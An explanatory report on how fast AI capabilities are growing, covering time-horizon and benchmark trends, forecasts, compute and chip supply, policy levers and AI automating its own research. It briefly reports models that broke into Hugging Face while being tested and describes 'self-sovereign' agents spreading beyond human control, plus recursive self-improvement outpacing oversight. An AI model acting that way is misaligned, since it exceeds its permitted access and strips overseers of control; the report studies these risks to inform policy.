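On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse when the work required judgement. For example, METR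 asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### A broader index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a useful check because it doesn't rely on timing people. The research organisation Epoch AI builds it by combining scores from dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch chooses these values so that a logistic function of α(C − D) fits the models' actual scores as closely as possible. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between index scores are meaningful.

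On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 (December 2024) about 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year compared with about eight. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by about 16 points a year. OpenAI uses its own version of the index and calculates a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) from the Russian technology site iXBT. Progress across the industry therefore sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

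Anthropic may be an exception. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the index. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes much of the publicly visible acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

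Naam also mentions a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. This agrees with Kokotajlo's estimate but isn't independent evidence for it, because the rule comes from the models METR measured.

Scores on individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that models must learn to solve without instructions. The best model scored below 1% at its release in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* points out that it used special software unavailable to rival developers. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July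 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 between those dates.

Both gains are real, but they exaggerate how suddenly AI improved. People design benchmarks to be slightly too hard for current models, so if the problems are similar in difficulty, a moderate improvement can take a model from near zero to nearly full marks.

### From two days to a month

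The horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to a working month, or about 167 hours. Counting from March 2026, an AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in spring 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in early 2028 if it doubles every seven months.

Few employers would be satisfied with a worker who fails half the time. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, and starting there adds two more doublings:

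| Doubling time | 16 hours to a month, at 50% success | 4 hours to a month, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 21.5 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 38 months |

Mythos Preview's horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80% imply that β is about 1 in the formula above. If the curve kept this shape, a model with a 50% horizon of a month would have an 80% horizon of about a week. On the same curve, Mythos Preview's 99% horizon is about ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks and even small flaws in a task would distort the result. The ten-minute figure is therefore only a rough indication of how much the horizon shrinks when higher reliability is required.

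The starting point could be wrong too. METR treats human completion times as exact, although some are based on a few attempts or on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the projected dates by 3.5 to 8.5 months.

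Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Frontier models crossed that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably made progress look faster than it was. However, the horizon also grew twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, after models had passed that range. It doubled every three to four months over that year, so Fithian's result doesn't explain the recent speed.

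METR prefers an exponential curve because it fits the data better than the alternatives METR tried. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it sees no sign that growth is slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and METR acknowledges that small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The past trend therefore can't show when growth will slow. The timing depends on inputs such as money, chips and research, which people may not be able to keep increasing at the same rate.

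### Tests and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. Most jobs aren't like that, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Naam thinks the gap is large even in AI research. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google from figures the companies published about their own staff's use of agents. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

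OpenAI's own figures look more impressive. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. If we fit METR's kind of curve to these four percentages, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon grows only from 13 minutes to 16.

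This is a crude calculation from two points in each month, and OpenAI's researchers may have given agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. Still, it suggests how OpenAI and Naam could both be right. Agents now often succeed at long tasks they used to fail, but they have become only slightly more dependable on short ones. Someone who can easily check the results and try again will benefit from the progress on long tasks. A hospital or a bank that needs the work to be right the first time may see much less improvement.

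### How far forecasters disagree

Forecasters disagree by more than 20 years, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
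| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. Its weaker milestone requires a single system to pass several tests, including a conversation test and a video game. The stronger one also requires a robot to assemble a model car. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are medians that assume AGI arrives before 2100, which its typical expert considered 80% likely.

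The definitions explain only part of the gap. AI that automates all white-collar work would come close to meeting the institute's definition, yet the AI Futures Project gives it a roughly even chance of arriving before 2028. The institute's panel answered months before METR reported on Anthropic, but that one report is unlikely to bring the experts' median forward by two decades.

That report did change the AI Futures Project's forecast. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect one in 2027. They infer from METR's findings that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. The evidence is difficult to check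 because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

People who accept the same trend can still predict different dates because they disagree about how long a horizon AI needs. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary to automate coding from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate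 how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

Earlier forecasts have erred in both directions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast, made at the start of 2026, that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of exceeding 15 hours. The best horizon had already reached about 12 hours in February. The Forecasting Research Institute also concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted progress that was too fast. Kokotajlo estimated in April that events were moving at about 65% of its pace, and Naam calculates that it overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Forecasters who expected slow progress on tests have done badly, as have those who expected success on tests to carry over quickly to ordinary work.

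### A forecast is not a fate

A steady trend shows what is likely to happen if people keep doing what they have been doing. In the test of room for choice, it gives an estimate of P(O | a) for that one action, and a chart of time horizons contains no information about other actions. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades partly because chipmakers planned their spending to keep up with it.

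Forecasts range from 2027 to 2050 because people know so little about the timing. That disagreement isn't evidence that a government could choose 2050, just as being unable to predict an earthquake in California doesn't mean anyone can prevent it.

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause.

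### Does capability decide what happens to society?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even rapid progress in AI would transform society slowly. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, and people using those products, and each stage moves at its own speed. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers, not just replace steam engines with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require evidence of safety. They reject technological determinism. In their view, institutions will have time to shape the results, so forecasts of AI capability are not enough to predict its effects on society.

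The figures for 2026 support them in part. According to Census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would take more than four years to reach 50%. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

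AI revenue is growing faster than these surveys suggest. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, and Kokotajlo reports that the company's annualised revenue has been growing tenfold each year. A few firms and programmers must be using AI very heavily while most use it lightly or not at all. The economy as a whole could still change slowly, although 40 years looks too long for software.

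The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI doesn't have to spread widely to speed up AI research. An AI company can use a new model before releasing it, without new buildings or a regulator's approval. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The company's researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. This heavy use shows that adoption inside a laboratory can take months while the rest of the economy takes years. It doesn't prove that research has sped up as much, because the agents still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

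Some of the dangers don't depend on wide adoption. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were still being tested. Slow adoption gives schools, employers and courts time to adapt, but it doesn't delay the development of dangerous models.

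## What produces the growth, and can people reduce it?

AI models improve mainly because companies train them with more compute each year and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data as a third input, though many estimates count better data as part of better algorithms. Chips, electricity, money and skilled people matter because they determine how much compute a company has and how well the company uses it. People have to order the chips, build the data centres and hire the researchers, so growth will slow if they change their minds or run short of something they need.

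### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) and other pages on Epoch's site. The figure for algorithms is an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024).

| Input | Growth per year | Range or earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training the largest language models | 5 times, since 2020 | 4 to 6 times (90% interval) |
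| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | – |
| Performance of AI chips per dollar | 1.49 times, since 2023 | Nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times, since 2024 | About 6 times in 2023 |
| Length of the largest training runs | 1.4 times, since 2020 | 1.3 to 1.5 times (90% interval) |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 times, since August 2024 | – |
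| Efficiency of algorithms | About 3 times, 2012 to 2023 | 1.8 to 5.3 times (95% interval) |

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance as the year before. Together these imply that compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the measured factor of five. If budgets stopped rising, better chips would increase training compute by a factor of only about 1.5 a year.

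Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI. This can't continue for long, because a company that spends too long on one model will lose to rivals who start later with better chips and methods. Epoch thinks runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and expects the largest to reach that length around 2027. Developers would then have to add chips faster to keep growth at the same pace.

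They may find that difficult, because the world's supply of new chips is growing half as fast as the largest training runs. Epoch AI sees some signs that supply growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided this limit by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Suppose a developer uses 10% of it (an invented figure). If the developer's compute grows five times a year and the world's grows 2.5 times, its share doubles every year and would pass 100% in a little over three years. Epoch AI expects that once the top developers hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

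Electricity use is rising too. AI chips worldwide needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at tens of gigawatts. The two totals may not cover the same equipment, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable growth rate. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Musk's company SpaceXAI, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

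The supply of researchers who can improve a frontier model is harder to measure. Drago considers talent the scarcest input, and mentions that one researcher turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. This suggests that such people are rare, but it is weak evidence of whether their number is growing.

### Plans that boards can revise

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. By the end of July, Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and Alphabet to $195–205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

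Boards can also scale back such plans. In February 2023 Meta cut its planned capital spending for the year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion. A board can decline to order the next data centre, although it can't recover what it has already spent, and breaking contracts is expensive.

Lenders and investors also increasingly influence the growth. In June, Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. A company that spends more than it brings in has to use its savings or raise money from others. The growth could therefore slow because investors lost confidence in the returns, even if nobody had decided to make AI safer.

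Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, shows how much planning and spending a regular trend can require. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps of what each had to deliver for the doubling to continue. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry could have ended the trend by spending less, but a single chipmaker that did so would mostly have lost customers to the others.

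### The arithmetic of effective compute

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, adopting it has the same effect as tripling a company's hardware. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated this gain from more than 200 evaluations of language models. They fitted a formula that relates a model's errors in predicting text to its size and the amount of text it was trained on, and let both count for more in later years. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months.

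Because the two factors multiply, so do their growth rates. Growth of five times a year in compute and three times in algorithms makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year. The time it takes to grow a thousandfold is:

years = ln 1000 / ln(growth per year)

The table applies this formula to several cases. They are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Case | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
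|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 2.6 |
| Training compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 3.4 |
| Budgets frozen, chips still improve | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.5 times | 4.6 |
| Compute frozen, algorithms unaffected | none | 3 times | 3 times | 6.3 |
| Compute frozen, algorithms slow down | none | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 17 |

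*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a model's general capability rises with training compute. On its scale, a thousandfold gain raises capability by slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Freezing compute would slow progress a great deal but not stop it. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that about 0.3 of this would remain if training compute stayed fixed. Under their formula for converting units into time horizons, time horizons would double about every seven and a half months instead of every four. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The remaining gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the doubling time could be anywhere from four and a half months to almost two years.

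### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether freezing compute also slows algorithmic progress, and this makes a difference of more than ten years. Researchers usually find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute as well. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use a standard model from the economics of ideas:

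dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra compute speeds up discovery. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of E. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of algorithms and of the time horizon.

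If experimental compute (E) stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow down gradually. Suppose E had been growing fivefold a year and λ is 1, so that twice the compute gives twice the rate of discovery. The growth rate of algorithms, measured on a log scale, would then halve in about seven months, from threefold a year to 1.7-fold, and keep falling. With λ at 0.5, halving would take about 15 months.

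Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their model, the slowdown delays a one-month time horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and the same horizon at 80% success by seven years. These dates assume the old doubling time of seven months. Time horizons have grown faster than that, so models may pass the one-month mark before any such slowdown begins, and the slowdown would then delay later milestones.

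Their evidence supports only part of the model. They compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that time horizons rose with training compute roughly as the model requires. But this comparison doesn't test the model's assumption that discovering new algorithms depends on compute. If the constraint is instead researchers' ideas and labour, algorithms could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips.

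Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a different connection between compute and algorithms. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time to measure how much compute each saved. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several scales. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

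The transformer's benefit thus grows with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. They attribute 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its data. The rule also saves more at larger scales, so some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may be the growing benefit of a few old ones as companies bought more chips. Limits on compute could also make such ideas harder to discover, because they look unimpressive in small experiments.

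Their experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Even the extrapolation stops well short of the largest models of 2023, and it leaves out later changes, such as training models to reason at length. A freeze on compute would probably slow algorithms as well, but nobody can yet say whether the result would be closer to six years or 17.

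### How few suppliers there are

Frontier AI depends on several products that only a few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

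Competition among chip designers has done little to reduce the dependence on TSMC. Google's chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's. Broadcom helps design them and ships them, and according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of those shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But TSMC makes both companies' chips, so a limit on its output would affect both.

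There are few buyers at the frontier too. Large American companies own most of the biggest systems, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), while Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, play a marginal role. Borretti asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He counts only two real frontier companies, both in the same city, and considers all of Europe irrelevant to the AI race, though even North Korea could build a nuclear weapon. He writes that so few people can advance the frontier that they keep moving between the same employers, and the companies adopt the same methods at about the same time.

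This concentration is a strong objection to comparing AI to a stream that will find its way around every barrier. But Borretti exaggerates the concentration. In late 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the ten best models came from at least three companies and were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress. If one leading company had stopped, another could have reached the same level within months.

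### Catching up, smuggling and stored hardware

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to match what somebody else has already built. Researchers call this catch-up progress, and it may be much faster than the threefold yearly gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tracked the least compute that anyone had used to reach each level of capability, using models from 2023 to 2025. That amount fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the levels.

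The estimates differ partly because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, whereas MIRI included the later stages. MIRI's figure may still be too high. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models can make up for less training by using more compute when they answer. The author expected 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who discussed the estimate with the author, agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

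Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today. In two years, matching its capability would cost about $110 million if the compute required falls threefold a year, or $2.5 million if it falls 20-fold. Dozens of organisations could afford $110 million, and many thousands could afford $2.5 million. A rule that applied only to training runs above a fixed size would soon stop covering models as capable as today's. However, catch-up progress makes existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce, and it wouldn't necessarily advance the frontier at the same speed. Some cheap models also learn from the outputs of stronger ones, which can't take them far past the best model available.

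Smuggling shows how well a limit on chips works in practice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on indictments and press reports of diverted chips, the other on the number of dealers in China and how much they sold. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also concluded that public records understate how many chips are diverted.

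The smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute but only 3% of the world's. They are enough to supply a serious competitor, so a limit that smugglers can evade won't keep a country out of the race. But they amount to less than half of the compute Colossus 2 alone now holds, and if several governments limited chip production itself, there would be fewer chips to smuggle.

Stopping production would still leave the existing chips, whose total computing power exceeded that of 15 million H100s in January 2026. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 15 million of them could have repeated the largest training run then known, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4, in about a day. Nobody could have done this in practice, because the chips are in many places and their owners use them for other work. But the existing stock is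 large enough that developers could continue to train larger models for some time by taking over chips that others now use.

A limit that lets hardware accumulate may also cause a jump when it ends. People call the unused capacity a hardware overhang. If governments capped the size of training runs for three years while the world's chip stock kept growing 2.5-fold each year, there would be about 16 times as many chips when the cap ended, and developers could put many of them to work at once. Any algorithm that works better at large scale would add to the jump. But on the recent trend, training compute would have grown 125-fold in those three years without the cap, so the jump would make up only part of the lost growth. Capping chip production as well would prevent most of the overhang.

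### Who could act, and how soon it would matter

The response times below are rough estimates.

| Decision | Who could make it | When frontier growth would slow |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops training larger models | Its management | Within months if it has a clear lead, otherwise hardly at all |
| Large companies cut investment | Their boards, or investors who refuse to finance them | After one to two years |
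| A limit on training runs and large experiments | The United States for its own companies, or with China for nearly all frontier developers | Within months |
| A halt to new large data centres | Each government on its own territory | After about two years |
| A halt to making AI chips | Taiwan alone for most of them, several governments for all | After one to three years |
| A halt to sales of lithography machines | The Netherlands, probably with American support | After several years |

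The delays depend on how long each stage takes. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so sites already under construction would keep adding capacity after a ban on new ones. Similarly, chip factories could keep using the lithography machines they already have. A limit on training and experiments would work much faster because it applies to chips already in use. The public might not notice for a while, though, because companies could still sell the unreleased models they already have.

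Algorithms are the hardest input to restrict directly. A government can forbid a company from running a large experiment, but it can't easily stop a researcher from having an idea or telling a colleague about it. Limiting the compute for experiments is more practical, but it works only to the extent that finding better algorithms depends on compute.

Automation could weaken that dependence. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers recursive self-improvement through software alone. If this process can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, a halt to new chips wouldn't prevent very rapid progress. To prevent that, governments would have to restrict how companies use the chips they already own.

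## Is AI already taking over its own development?

A freeze on chips would slow AI much less if AI systems could do the research that improves them. In September 2026, several people in the industry said this had begun. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He warned that, if left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Axios reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie as saying that people who think they can control the speed of AI are "just deluding themselves".

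The claim that AI is taking over its own development could mean that AI does most of the work, that AI decides which work to do, or that people can no longer stop it. AI could write all of a company's code while people still chose every experiment and could shut the system down. People can also lose the ability to stop an AI system that does no research, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its parameters and thousands of people have copied them.

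### How much of the work AI does

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models |
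| How often Claude beat human researchers at research decisions | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Agent work per day for the median OpenAI researcher | Near $0, February 2026 | $2,400, October 2026 | OpenAI |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve | 1 | 1.9, since October 2025 | METR, on Anthropic's version of the index |

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, though The Decoder's headline put it at over 90%. Either way, it is a poor measure of the pace of research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Research didn't become eight times as fast, because writing code is only part of it. Suppose coding takes 60% of the time in a project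 and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 46% of the original time, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Human review of the code is now the slow step at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26% figure, is an attempt to measure the work itself. In the index, Claude "leads" a piece of work if Claude does most of it under human supervision, so the index measures who does the work more than who decides what work to do. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may overrate work by models like itself.

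In September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Even so, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $150 in early July to $600 by late August, according to a chart from the announcement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Willison guesses that use rose because staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending figures don't measure what the research achieved.

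### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an outside test by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the answers weren't online. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credits for experiments to write its own paper. A researcher who had worked on the original paper, and so knew the question better than almost anyone, then graded the agent's paper.

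The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every fault in their computing environment, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question on this had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers first tried, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

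Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written them. Developers have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier development requires open-ended research. Much of that development may consist of raising a measurable score, and agents have already beaten human experts at some such tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 couldn't direct a research project well, but weaker evidence about how much they can speed one up.

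Anthropic's figure of 64% for research decisions supports the opposite conclusion. The two results are compatible, because choosing the best of several next steps is easier than noticing, days into a project, that the whole approach has failed.

### When improvement feeds on itself

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. That doesn't follow if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The model of algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues used can represent both effects, with research effort R in place of experimental compute and A standing for AI's capability as well as the efficiency of its algorithms:

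dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

As before, β stands for ideas getting harder to find and λ for the payoff from extra effort. Now suppose that AI does the research and that doubling A doubles R. Replacing R with A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as AI improves. If λ is smaller, AI keeps improving, but growth slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes eight months, roughly how long algorithms have taken to double in efficiency. The values of λ and β are only illustrations.

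| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 7% less time | 4.3 months | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | The same | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 11% more time | 20 months | 11 years |

Ten doublings are about a thousandfold gain. In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula reaches infinity after about ten years. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth of this kind. Real growth would hit a physical limit first, but it could go very far before then. Even in the last row, where progress is slowing, AI research makes a thousandfold gain in 11 years.

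A fixed supply of chips weakens the loop because AI can multiply researchers but not the computers they run experiments on. Suppose labour and experiments each account for half of research effort, and compute for experiments stays fixed. The exponent then becomes λ/2 − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, instead of 7% less time. The loop would accelerate only if labour accounted for more than 83% of the effort.
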